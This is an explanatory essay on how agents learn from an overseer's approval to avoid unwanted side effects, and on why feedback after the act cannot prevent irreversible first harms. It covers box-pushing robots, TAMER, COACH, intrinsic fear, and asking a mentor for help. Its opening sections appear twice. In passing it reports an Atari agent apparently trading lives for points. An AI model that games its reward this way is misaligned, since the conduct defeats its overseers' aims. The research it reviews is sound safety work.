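# How an agent can learn that a side effect is unwanted without first causing it

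## How disapproval teaches an agent to avoid side effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to complete a task, and a side effect is a change it makes to its surroundings beyond what the task requires. Side effects can be harmless or even welcome, but researchers study them because some are unwanted, and the term on its own normally means an unwanted one. A common way to teach an agent to avoid them is to have a person, the overseer, approve or disapprove of its actions. This takes little effort from the overseer and works well enough for everyday nuisances. But if the overseer judges only what the agent has already done, the agent learns that an effect is unwanted by causing it.

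### The box and the rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to push a box from one spot to another as quickly as possible, with a rug lying across the shortest path. The robot's model of the room includes everything that affects speed, but nobody thought to include the fact that pushing a box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot therefore takes the shortest path and pushes the box over the rug.

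The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of *states*, the situations the robot can be in; *actions*, the things it can do there; a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action; and a *reward*, a number that scores an action in a state. In the simulated version of the example, the room is a 15-by-15 grid. A state records where the robot is, whether it is pushing the box, and what kind of surface lies under it. Every action takes one unit of time, so the quickest route earns the highest reward. A *policy* specifies which action the robot takes in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average.

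The robot dirties the rug because crossing it saves one move, which is enough to make that route optimal for the reward its designers wrote down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general pattern. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

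Designers can add a penalty for damaging the rug to the agent's reward, and this works for any side effect they anticipate. Amodei and colleagues agree that it would work for their own example, a vase in a robot's path. But they point out that the robot could cause many other disruptions, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every one in advance.

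Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's (2020) survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, gives three reasons why knowledge about side effects is missing. Side effects are hard to identify during design. The place where people use a system often differs from the place where its makers tested it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and the problem was discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. And some effects are unwanted only because a particular user dislikes them. This last reason seems to me the hardest to address, since even a complete list of effects wouldn't show how much a user minds each one. An owner who dislikes a dirty rug may still accept it if the route that keeps the rug clean takes ten times as long.

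## How disapproval teaches an agent to avoid side effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to complete a task, and a side effect is a change it makes to its surroundings beyond what the task requires. Side effects can be harmless or even welcome, but researchers study them because of the unwanted ones, and the term normally refers to those. A common way to teach an agent to avoid them is to have a person, the overseer, approve or disapprove of its actions. This method requires little skill from the overseer and works well enough for everyday nuisances. But if the overseer judges only what the agent has already done, the agent has to cause an unwanted effect to learn that it is unwanted.

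### The box and the rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box from one spot to another as quickly as possible, with a rug lying across the shortest path. The robot's model of the room includes everything that affects speed. Its designers didn't think to include that pushing a box over a rug dirties the rug, so the robot takes the shortest path and pushes the box over it.

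The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of *states*, the situations the robot can be in; *actions*, the things it can do; a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action; and a *reward*, a number that scores an action in a state. In the simulated version of the example, the room is a 15-by-15 grid. A state records where the robot is, whether it is pushing the box, and what kind of surface is under it. Every action takes one unit of time, so the quickest route has the highest reward. A *policy* specifies which action the robot takes in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward on average.

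The robot that dirties the rug is following an optimal policy for the reward its designers wrote down, under which saving one move is enough reason to cross the rug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains more generally that when an objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent is in effect indifferent to the others and may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

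The obvious fix is to account for the rug in the reward, which works for any side effect the designers anticipate. Amodei and colleagues say this of their own example, a vase in a robot's way. But they point out that the robot might cause many other disruptions, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalize every one beforehand.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give three reasons why an agent may lack knowledge of its side effects. First, side effects are hard to identify at the design stage. Second, people often use a system in a different setting from the one where its makers tested it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only once the machines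 were in use in Asia. Third, some effects are unwanted only because a particular user dislikes them. This last reason is probably the hardest to overcome, since even a complete list of effects would not show how much a user minds each one. An owner who minds a dirty rug may still put up with it if the route that keeps it clean takes ten times as long.

### From approval to a penalty

What the designers cannot list, an overseer can still teach. In their 2022 paper Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the robot's original reward alone and put a second quantity beside it, the penalty function. This is a learned cost, P(s, a), that the robot attaches to taking action a in state s because of its side effects. Ideally the overseer would state the exact penalty for each such pair. People can rarely do that, so the researchers also consider plain approval, and they turn each verdict into a number:

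- P(s, a) = 0 if the overseer approves of action a in state s;
- P(s, a) = k if the overseer disapproves.

The constant k is the same for every disapproved action. In the experiments, it equals the largest penalty in the problem. For the box-pushing robot, k is 10, the true penalty for a severe side effect. A mild side effect, which occurs on a different kind of surface, has a true penalty of 5.

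An overseer who can only approve or reject an action cannot express three grades of harm (none, mild and severe), so they must choose whether to reject mild side effects. Under *strict approval*, the overseer rejects every action that has a side effect. The robot then gives mild and severe dirt the same penalty of 10, and if every route has a side effect, it has no reason to prefer a mild one. Under *lenient approval*, the overseer rejects only severe side effects, so mild dirt gets a penalty of 0 and the robot never stops causing it. Strict approval seems better when a clean route exists. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the overseer attach a severity to each disapproval, which yields penalties of 0, 5 and 10 for the three grades.

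No overseer will judge every action in every square, so the robot has to predict the verdicts for cases nobody has judged. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a random forest, a standard statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the penalty from the action, whether the robot is pushing the box, and what surface it is on. Disapproval on one square of rug can therefore count against pushing the box on all the others. What the robot learns also depends on which features its states record. If they left out the surface, the overseer would seem to approve of pushing the box at one moment and disapprove of it the next, and the robot could not learn what caused the difference.

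### One round of learning

This mapping does not specify when the verdict arrives. The approval queries in the 2022 paper concern randomly chosen pairs of state and action, which the robot need not carry out. In the more familiar arrangement, the overseer watches the agent act and then judges what it did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that standard algorithms work this way, with the agent receiving feedback on an action in a given state only when it takes that action in that state.

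Suppose the direct route takes six moves, two of them across the rug, and the detour takes eight. Before any feedback, the penalty is zero everywhere. Anand and Saisubramanian explicitly assume that an agent with no prior knowledge of side effects starts by treating all its actions as free of them. The robot therefore sets off on the direct route because it is shorter.

With its third move, the robot pushes the box onto the rug and dirties it, before the overseer has given any verdict. The overseer then sees the mark and disapproves. The robot records a penalty of 10 for pushing a box on that surface, its statistical model extends the penalty to the second rug square, and it replans its route. If time and penalty are added together, as they are (with adjustable weights) in Anand and Saisubramanian, another trip by the direct route would now total 6 + 10 + 10 = 26, against 8 for the way round.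 The 2022 paper instead ranks the task above avoiding side effects, but allows a fixed amount of lost time, called slack, for avoiding them. With a slack of two moves, the result is the same, and the robot goes round from the next trip on.

The overseer's disapproval has protected the rug on every later trip, but the robot made the first mark before it had any information that could have prevented it.

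### TAMER and COACH

Two early methods for learning from approval of actions an agent has already taken appear often in this literature. Their inventors wanted people without programming skills to be able to train an agent, and did not design the methods for side effects in particular.

In Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), a trainer watches the agent and sends a positive or negative signal, for instance by pressing a button. The agent fits a model of these signals and takes whichever action the model predicts the trainer will like best. It doesn't plan further ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already weighed the long-term consequences. Most later work restricts the signal to −1 or +1, according to *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). When Knox and Stone tested their method on Tetris, the agent cleared about 66 lines by its third game. The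 self-taught programs they compared it with had cleared five lines or none by then, though several far outperformed it after hundreds or thousands of games. The agent learns that a move is unwanted only after making it, and because feedback arrives one step late, it may repeat the move before the punishment for the first one reaches it. This is acceptable in Tetris, where the worst a bad move can do is lose the game.

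MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. COACH treats a trainer's feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. This design follows from an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. All the trainers eventually saw the dog take the same mediocre first step, which they rated on a scale from −50 to 50. Those whose dog had behaved badly before gave it 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had always been mediocre gave it −18.3, so the ratings depended on what the trainers had come to expect. This is a reason to be careful about treating disapproval as a fixed property of an action, since an overseer whose last robot tore the rug may well approve of one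 that only dirties it.

As in TAMER, the agent selects an action, executes it, and then receives feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues say human feedback usually lags the action by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their test robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make about 6 to 24 more decisions before the trainer's reaction to any one of them arrived. The algorithm credits the feedback to the earlier action, so the agent learns which action the trainer was reacting to, but only after it has acted. Researchers have since built deep-learning versions of both methods, in which feedback still follows the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) compares them in Minecraft, with agents that learn from the raw screen image.

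### Costly, irreversible, one-time, catastrophic

How much the delay matters depends on the effect. Smashing an heirloom causes a great loss, can't be undone, can't happen again to the same heirloom, and is something its owner would not have allowed under any conditions. These four properties are separate, but they are easy to confuse because the memorable examples have all of them.

An effect is *costly* if the loss is large compared with what the task is worth, whether or not anyone can repair it. Saisubramanian and colleagues, in the 2020 survey, mention marks on a wall, which a coat of paint removes. If a robot gouges every wall of a long corridor, the repair is expensive, but the corridor can be sound again a week later. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade the actions of software agents by how far someone can undo them. They also treat severity as a separate question,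 because an action whose effects can later be repaired may still do serious harm in the meantime.

An effect is *irreversible* if no available action restores the earlier state at acceptable cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also takes cost into account, counting an action as irreversible when compensation for it does not exist or is prohibitively expensive. Definitions differ more on who must be able to restore the earlier state. The 2020 survey calls an effect reversible if the agent or anyone else can repair it, whereas the side effects in the 2022 experiments are irreversible only in the sense that the robot cannot repair them. For software agents, *CoAgent* (2026) describes sending external mail and making a payment as acts that no program can reverse. Irreversible acts can be trivial. Breaking one tumbler from a full cupboard is permanent, but the tumbler costs very little and plenty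 of others remain.

An irreversible side effect is not always unwanted. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither robot can undo what it did, but only the second robot's task required it. They also observe that a simple test of whether the old state is still reachable gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred.

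A *one-time* effect can happen only once, so learning from it cannot prevent a repeat. Breaking the only vase in the house is an example, but breaking the first of a hundred is not, provided the agent's penalty function carries over from one vase to the next. Most one-time effects are also irreversible, because the agent could break a restored vase again. A one-time effect can be reversible only if the occasion for it will not recur, as when a robot hired to clear a house on moving day scuffs a door frame, somebody wipes the mark off, and the robot never works in a house again.

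*Catastrophic* is the word most likely to mislead, because in the technical papers it has little to do with scale. It covers errors that nobody can repair and errors that the overseer will never accept, and papers differ in which kind they emphasize. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reserves the term for actions so harmful that the agent should never take them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) applies it to any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a single robotic vehicle. Read literally, only the second definition includes the tumbler. An event can also count as catastrophic only because the overseers have ruled it out. *Trial without Error* (2017) declares it catastrophic for the paddle in the video game Pong to go near the bottom of the screen, although in the ordinary game this carries no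 penalty, can be reversed by moving the paddle up, and can happen any number of times.

The method that turns disapproval into a penalty is meant for only some side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their 2022 paper to side effects that are "undesirable, but not safety-critical", that always follow from the same action in the same state, and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task. The first restriction limits how severe a side effect can be, but the effect need not be reversible. From the robot's point of view, the rug in their experiments stays dirty. In a 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that the method is unsuitable when a side effect endangers safety, because it puts completing the task ahead of avoiding side effects. The method therefore covers a robot that dirties a rug, but not a self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals.

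## Why disapproval after the act comes too late for some harms

The box-pushing robot left one mark on the rug before it learned anything, and most owners would call that a fair price for a robot that goes round the rug ever after. If an heirloom vase stands in its path instead, the same procedure leaves the vase in pieces and the robot with a penalty function that records, quite accurately, that the owner minded. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

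1. The agent learns that an action is bad only from a judgment of that action or a similar one.
2. The overseer judges only actions that the agent has executed.
3. Nobody can undo the effect.
4. The agent will at some point execute a harmful action before anyone has judged it or anything like it.

It follows that the agent causes the first harm of each kind while the penalty for it is still zero, and that nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Premise 3 supports only the second half of that conclusion. If somebody can repair the damage, the agent still causes a first harm, but that harm is an ordinary part of learning.

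Two harms are "similar" here if a verdict on one changes how the agent treats the other, and the owner may well group them differently. The box-pushing robot treated all the rug squares as one kind, but a robot that recorded only its position would have had to dirty each square to learn that this was unwanted.

*Trial without Error* comes close to asserting premise 1, but only for *model-free* agents, which learn from the results of their actions without building a model of how the world works. Without prior knowledge, such an agent won't avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one and had a bad result. So the premise is true of a large and popular class of agents, but not of all agents.

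The remedies make different premises false. Premise 2 is false if the overseer can judge actions that never took place in the real house, either by answering the agent's hypothetical queries or by watching it in a simulator. Approval before execution also makes premise 2 false, and if every action needs approval, premise 4 is false too, because the agent never takes an unjudged action. Premise 3 is false if the action can be undone. Premise 4 is also false if the agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, or keeps to a cautious default until it has feedback. Premise 1 is false if the agent starts with knowledge that it didn't get from verdicts on its actions.

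### What one disapproval can save

Suppose an agent will have *m* opportunities to cause a harm that does *h* of damage each time. Without correction, it may take every opportunity and do *mh* of damage. If the overseer disapproves straight after the first harm, the agent has already done *h* of damage, so the disapproval prevents at most (*m* − 1)*h*.

An owner of fifty ordinary vases worth $20 each has $1,000 at stake, loses $20 when the first one breaks, and can save up to $980 by disapproving. An owner of one heirloom worth $1,000 has the same amount at stake, but *m* is 1, so disapproval saves nothing, even though the overseer is just as attentive and the agent learns just as well.

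The formula gives an upper limit, and delay is one ordinary reason for falling short of it. Anand and Saisubramanian define negative side effects as immediate, so the overseer has something to see as soon as the agent acts. But suppose a robot polishes ten vases a day with a cleaner that dulls the glaze overnight. It has ruined ten vases before the first complaint, which can save at most the remaining forty. In general, if the agent causes a harm *d* times before the first verdict arrives, the verdict prevents at most (*m* − *d*)*h*.

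The probability of the harm makes a bigger difference to how much disapproval can prevent. Suppose the robot passes fifty vases and has a 2 percent chance of knocking over each one. Without feedback, it breaks one vase on average. If it stops for good after the first disapproval, the average is the probability that it breaks any vase, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. The feedback therefore saves about a third of a vase on average, whereas it would save 49 if the robot were certain to break every vase it passed. A rare enough harm behaves much like a one-time harm, even when it could be repeated many times, because most of the expected damage comes from the first occurrence.

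The loss that feedback cannot prevent also grows with every new kind of thing the agent can damage. If the house also contains eight other things, each worth $100 and each vulnerable in its own way, such as a table to heat or a socket to water, a lesson about one doesn't carry over to any of the others. The owner now has $2,800 at stake, with $1,000 in ordinary vases, $1,000 in the heirloom and $800 in the rest. The first harms alone come to $20 + $1,000 + $800 = $1,820, so even perfect feedback after the act can save at most $980, or 35 percent. For *n* unrelated kinds, the loss that feedback cannot prevent is *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ, where *h*ᵢ is the loss from the first harm of kind *i*.

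In the worst case, an agent that learns only from disapproval after the act has to make a very large number of different mistakes. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, from 2000, includes a problem in which only one of *N* outputs is right and the agent can find it only by trying. Whatever order the agent tries them in, the right output could be last, so no agent can guarantee fewer than *N* − 1 errors. If the answer is a string of ten binary digits, *N* is 1,024 and the agent may make 1,023 errors. Those errors would be harmless for someone trying combinations on a lock, but not if every wrong combination broke something.

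### Heaven or Hell

Better reasoning alone doesn't solve this problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single choice, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Any rule it uses to choose leads to permanently low reward in some possible world. The agent gets evidence about which action was better only after it has chosen, when it can no longer change the outcome.

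Hutter had described the same predicament in his 2000 paper. In one world, a first output of 0 earns 1 credit in every round, and a first output of 1 earns nothing. In the other world, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that knows which world it is in collects *T* credits over *T* rounds. If it doesn't know, then whichever first output it chooses, it collects 0 in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin would raise its average to *T*/2 in both worlds, but it would still collect nothing half the time.

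Hutter suggested counting the agent's mistake as one wrong decision instead of *T* lost credits, because he thought it unfair to blame anybody much for a single wrong choice made with too little information. This seems right as an assessment of the agent's reasoning. But Plaut and colleagues object to a family of measures built on the same idea, which compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. All actions in Hell are equally good, so an agent that has just arrived there scores perfectly from then on. They point out that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

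The Heaven or Hell problem leaves out an option that most real agents have, which is to take neither action. A household robot, for example, can usually stand still. An agent that never tries anything new may miss out on a great deal, because the untried action might have been the one that led to Heaven. Still, it may be well worth accepting a small known loss to avoid a large permanent one, and the problem doesn't rule that out for an agent that has a third, safe action.

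Plaut and colleagues group the responses to this problem by what they assume. Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, either because somebody periodically resets it to the start or because it can get from any situation to any other. This assumption contradicts premise 3. A smaller body of work assumes that the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, for instance because it has been told exactly which actions are catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues take the least common approach, which lets the agent ask a mentor for help. They prove that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

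### Why an agent would do the harmful thing at all

There are two separate reasons to expect that the robot will touch the vase, although premise 4 seems the easiest to doubt because a robot could work in a house for years without doing so.

The simpler route to harm is that the harmful action may be the efficient way to do the task, as crossing the rug was. An agent can cause harm this way without experimenting, whenever its default penalty is zero and the harmful action helps with its task.

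The other reason is exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about asymptotically optimal agents. Such an agent, placed in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate, may make any number of early mistakes but eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. The theorem assumes that nothing the agent can do in its actual environment brings near-perfect reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or reach a point where it no longer has any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem also covers side effects such as the smashing of an heirloom.

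The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. If it stopped trying one, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An environment that works this way could look exactly like the real one up to that attempt, so an agent that has to do well in every such environment can't ignore it. If every attempt has at least some fixed probability ε of causing the event, the chance of avoiding the event in *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With ε at 1 percent, the chance of avoiding it in 500 attempts is below 1 percent.

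The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that isn't asymptotically optimal. AIXI, the idealised agent introduced in Hutter's 2000 paper, weighs every computable environment by its probability and maximizes expected reward, and it may eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 1/2. The unfamiliar one may give nothing forever, which the agent considers 50 percent likely, or it may give a reward of 1 from some unknown time on. At the start, trying the unfamiliar action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward, and it is better off avoiding it from then on.

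Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. They regard the Bayesian agent's refusal to explore further as reasonable in much the same way.

This limits premise 4, but less than it may appear. The agent in the example stops exploring because of its beliefs about what the unfamiliar action might do, and those beliefs need a source. It also tries the action early on, before it stops exploring. In the example it loses one step's reward by doing so, but a single try is enough to cause a one-time harm.

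### A larger penalty

Even a very large penalty can't deter an agent from causing a serious harm the first time if the agent learns only from verdicts on its own actions. Large penalties deter people, up to a point, because people can read the law before breaking it. If the box-pushing robot's penalty *k* were 10,000 instead of 10, the robot would still expect its first trip across the rug to take six moves and incur no penalty, and its estimate would change only for the second trip. And because the method assigns the same *k* to every action the overseer rejects, a robot that adds time and penalties together would then go thousands of moves out of its way to avoid a faint mark.

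Penalizing an agent for the first harm may also fail to prevent the next one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends blocking unacceptable actions rather than discouraging them, because larger rewards later can compensate for a negative one. An agent with a wrong model of the world may expect such rewards where there are none. Blocking, however, requires the overseer to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

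An agent may forget even a penalty too large for any later reward to offset. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It trains the network on a store of its experiences. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, the store holds fewer of them, and in time the old ones drop out. Further training can then shift the network's estimates for the forgotten situations until the agent walks back into them, however large the original penalty was. The paper illustrates this with an imagined self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

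In a very simple game built to show this, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and on each turn it moves a small step left or right. It gets more reward the higher it stands, but if it goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the round ends. The solution is to go left above a certain height and right below it. A DQN quickly learns to stay on the hill, but with further training it ends up always moving right and falls off the edge.

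Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, gives the agent a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the agent adds the last few states before it to a danger list and the earlier states of that round to a safe list. The fear radius sets how many steps back the danger list reaches. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from the two lists. The agent then lowers its estimate of an action's value by λ*F*(*s*), where *F*(*s*) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the state *s* that the action leads to and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent keeps the danger list permanently so that it doesn't forget which states came before a catastrophe.

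On the hill, with a fear radius of five steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. In a second game, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius sometimes failed. In the bad runs, the fear network's warning came exactly five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover, and a radius of 20 worked far better. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often, but this didn't help. In three Atari games, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear raised the score every time. But in one of them, *Seaquest*, the agent died about as often as before, and they suspect that it had found a way to trade lives for points, which would be another case of the compensation problem.

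For the heirloom, though, it matters that a state joins the danger list only after a catastrophe has followed it. Lipton and colleagues need somebody or something to recognize a catastrophe only "after the fact", which makes their method easy to apply but leaves the fear network with nothing to learn from until the first disaster. Intrinsic fear keeps the agent from forgetting, which makes (*m* − 1)*h* a more realistic estimate of the harm feedback can prevent, but it doesn't reduce the remaining *h*.

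These experiments date from 2016 to 2018 and used small networks that learned each game from scratch. *Trial without Error* (2017) also found that agents kept causing catastrophes despite enormous penalties. Together, the results show that forgetting can happen, but they are weak evidence about how common it is in today's far larger systems, which learn differently.

### Learning from mild harms and near misses

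A more promising objection relies on the words "or a similar one" in premise 1. Perhaps the agent could learn not to break the heirloom by breaking a cheap tumbler first, or by wobbling the heirloom and being told off.

Disapproval of a minor harm can sometimes teach an agent to avoid a worse one. A robot that meets with disapproval after scuffing a wall has learned something that applies to gouging it, since both involve the same contact with the same surface and differ mainly in force. Similarly, disapproval for knocking over a tumbler can raise the penalty for knocking over a vase if the agent's states include how fragile an object is, but it may not if they include only the object's position and size.

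*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* gives a precise version of this idea, which its authors call local generalization. Let *x* be the agent's present situation and *x*′ an earlier one in which a mentor showed it what to do. Let μ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on this step. The assumption is that

|μ(*x*, the mentor's action for *x*) − μ(*x*, the mentor's action for *x*′)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

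where *L* is a fixed number. In words, if the agent borrows the action that was right in a similar situation, it adds at most *L* times the distance to its risk. Say *L* is 2. For a situation at a distance of 0.01, borrowing adds at most 2 percentage points of risk. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 100 percentage points, so there is no guarantee left. Generalization of this kind is genuinely useful, and its usefulness runs out exactly where the new situation stops resembling the old one.

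Many serious harms have no milder version that an agent could learn from first. A robot can mop next to an electrical socket a hundred times without harm before water gets in. Approval of those harmless passes may even make things worse, because an agent can generalize from approval as readily as from disapproval. Lipton and colleagues describe a robot barber that gets positive feedback for a closer shave, which encourages it to press closer and at a steeper angle, even though disaster lies just past the best shave. In their hill example, too, the highest reward is right beside the drop. In such cases, an agent that extrapolates from feedback on similar actions will move towards the harm.

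Near misses also have to be noticed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* points out that in the real world one observes whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was, though some close calls may be detectable. Suppose a robot's route past the heirloom vase carries a 1 percent risk of knocking it over. The vase has a 99 percent chance of surviving the first trip, and if it does, an overseer who judges by results will approve. Under the rule that turns verdicts into penalties, approval means a penalty of 0, so the robot now has evidence that a dangerous route is fine. An overseer who saw how close the robot came could rightly disapprove, but that takes more attention and better judgment than spotting a broken vase.

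### Knowledge from elsewhere

People don't learn everything from experience. *Trial without Error* gives the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals to which no human has ever been exposed. An agent might similarly build a good model of the world by exploring only where it is safe, then use that model to work out which actions are catastrophic without trying any of them.

This is a sound objection to premise 1, but it raises the question of how the agent would know which actions are catastrophic. The designers can supply some of that knowledge, but the problem began with side effects they hadn't anticipated. Human demonstrations can also supply some by giving the agent reasonably safe behaviour to start from. *Trial without Error* warns that any departure from what the human would have done may still be unsafe, and that further training by trial and error can bring back catastrophic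 behaviour. Theorists who assume that the agent already knows which actions are catastrophic are assuming the knowledge that the overseer was meant to provide.

A model of the world may also predict that the vase will fall and shatter without predicting whether the owner would mind. That is a fact about the owner, which is harder to learn by the chemist's kind of inference. A system trained on a lot of human writing presumably starts with a fair idea that people dislike having their heirlooms smashed, so premise 1 is much less plausible for it than for the box-pushing robot. It will know less about what one particular household cares about, such as a chipped mug on the windowsill that nobody is allowed to move.

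### Most harms are repairable

The last objection is that this argument gives too much weight to irreplaceable things such as heirlooms. People can fix most of the mistakes a household robot or an office program makes, and learning from those mistakes is a good method.

Late disapproval is less of a problem when the harm can be repaired. If somebody can repair a harm of size *h* for a smaller cost *r*, the first occurrence costs only *r*. In the house with $2,800 at stake, suppose a repairer can fix each of the eight vulnerable things for $15. The loss that feedback can't prevent then falls from $1,820 to $1,140, and $1,000 of that is the heirloom. Earlier feedback would also help less with some side effects, because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their 2020 survey, an agent can't avoid all of them while doing its task. If the only way to the far side of the room leads over the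 rug, earlier feedback would have let the owner call off the job, but it wouldn't have shown the robot a cleaner route. Saisubramanian and colleagues also argue that side effects short of catastrophe deserve attention in their own right. For many of those, feedback after the act is adequate.

The fact that most harms are repairable doesn't justify assuming that all of them are. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with another standard simplification, that random errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the errors don't follow one, but an algorithm that assumes it can recover from every mistake may fail catastrophically, because it doesn't account for catastrophes. Developers could let an agent make its mistakes in a laboratory where they can reverse everything it does. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general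 agent will still meet situations outside the laboratory that it didn't meet inside, and that some of those will involve things nobody can repair.

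## Asking about actions the agent does not carry out

Before any box has touched a rug, the robot can ask the rug's owner about a dirty mark, and the owner can say that they would mind one. A question like this, about an action the agent isn't carrying out, is called a hypothetical query. It makes premise 2 false because the overseer no longer judges only executed actions. Recordings of what somebody else did can serve the same purpose. Neither method needs a simulator, but each protects the heirloom only if the agent gets the relevant verdict before it acts.

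### Hypothetical queries

For the approval queries in the 2022 study by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot picks a state and an action at random, such as pushing the box to the right from a particular square, and asks whether that would be acceptable. It never asks about the same pair twice. Once it has asked all the questions it is allowed, it fits its penalty function to the answers and plans a route. In principle, it can do all of this before it moves.

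The study compared several kinds of feedback on two simulated tasks, each on a 15-by-15 grid. One was the box-pushing task, and in the other a car has to reach a goal at the lowest cost, where each move costs 1 at high speed or 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby, the same as for mild and severe dirt in box-pushing. Each task had five layouts, and the results are averages over 100 trials. The idealised overseer always answered correctly.

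| Format | What the overseer does | Does the agent have to act? | Result as the budget grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | States the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | No | Far fewer side effects after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Rejects any action with a side effect | No | Far fewer side effects after 500 queries, if a clean route existed |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | No | Less improvement, because the agent never learned about mild effects |
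| Corrections | Watches the agent, stops it and names a better action | Yes | Needed the least feedback |
| Demonstrations | Does the whole task while the agent observes | No, but the overseer does | Better than no feedback, but side effects sometimes persisted however many demonstrations there were |

The good result for strict approval is encouraging because the overseer only had to answer yes or no. Strict approval did worse when every route had a side effect.

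Corrections were efficient because each one gives the robot an acceptable action for that state, but they are also the format that requires the robot to act. The robot sets off on its usual route, and the overseer has to notice a bad action and stop it in time. A slow reaction may only leave a rug slightly dirty, but the overseer may get only one chance to save an heirloom.

The robot poses no such risk while it watches demonstrations, but they are less informative than they seem. The robot compares the owner's action in each state with the one it had planned, and treats any difference as a sign that its own action is bad. If the owner happens to walk to the left of a chair, a robot that planned to pass on the right will learn to avoid the right, although both sides are fine. It also learns nothing about the parts of the room where the owner never went.

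In the study, the robot also learned by exploring, but in a simulator, because exploring in the real world can be dangerous. Exploration mostly covered the area around the robot's usual route, much less of the grid than random queries covered. The robot still learned enough to avoid most side effects, since the squares near its route were often the ones that mattered for its task. This suggests that a robot that can ask only a limited number of questions should use many of them on places it expects to go.

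### Why 500 questions may not be enough

Random questions worked in the box-pushing task partly because an answer about one rug square applied to all the others, which made the harmful cases easy to find.

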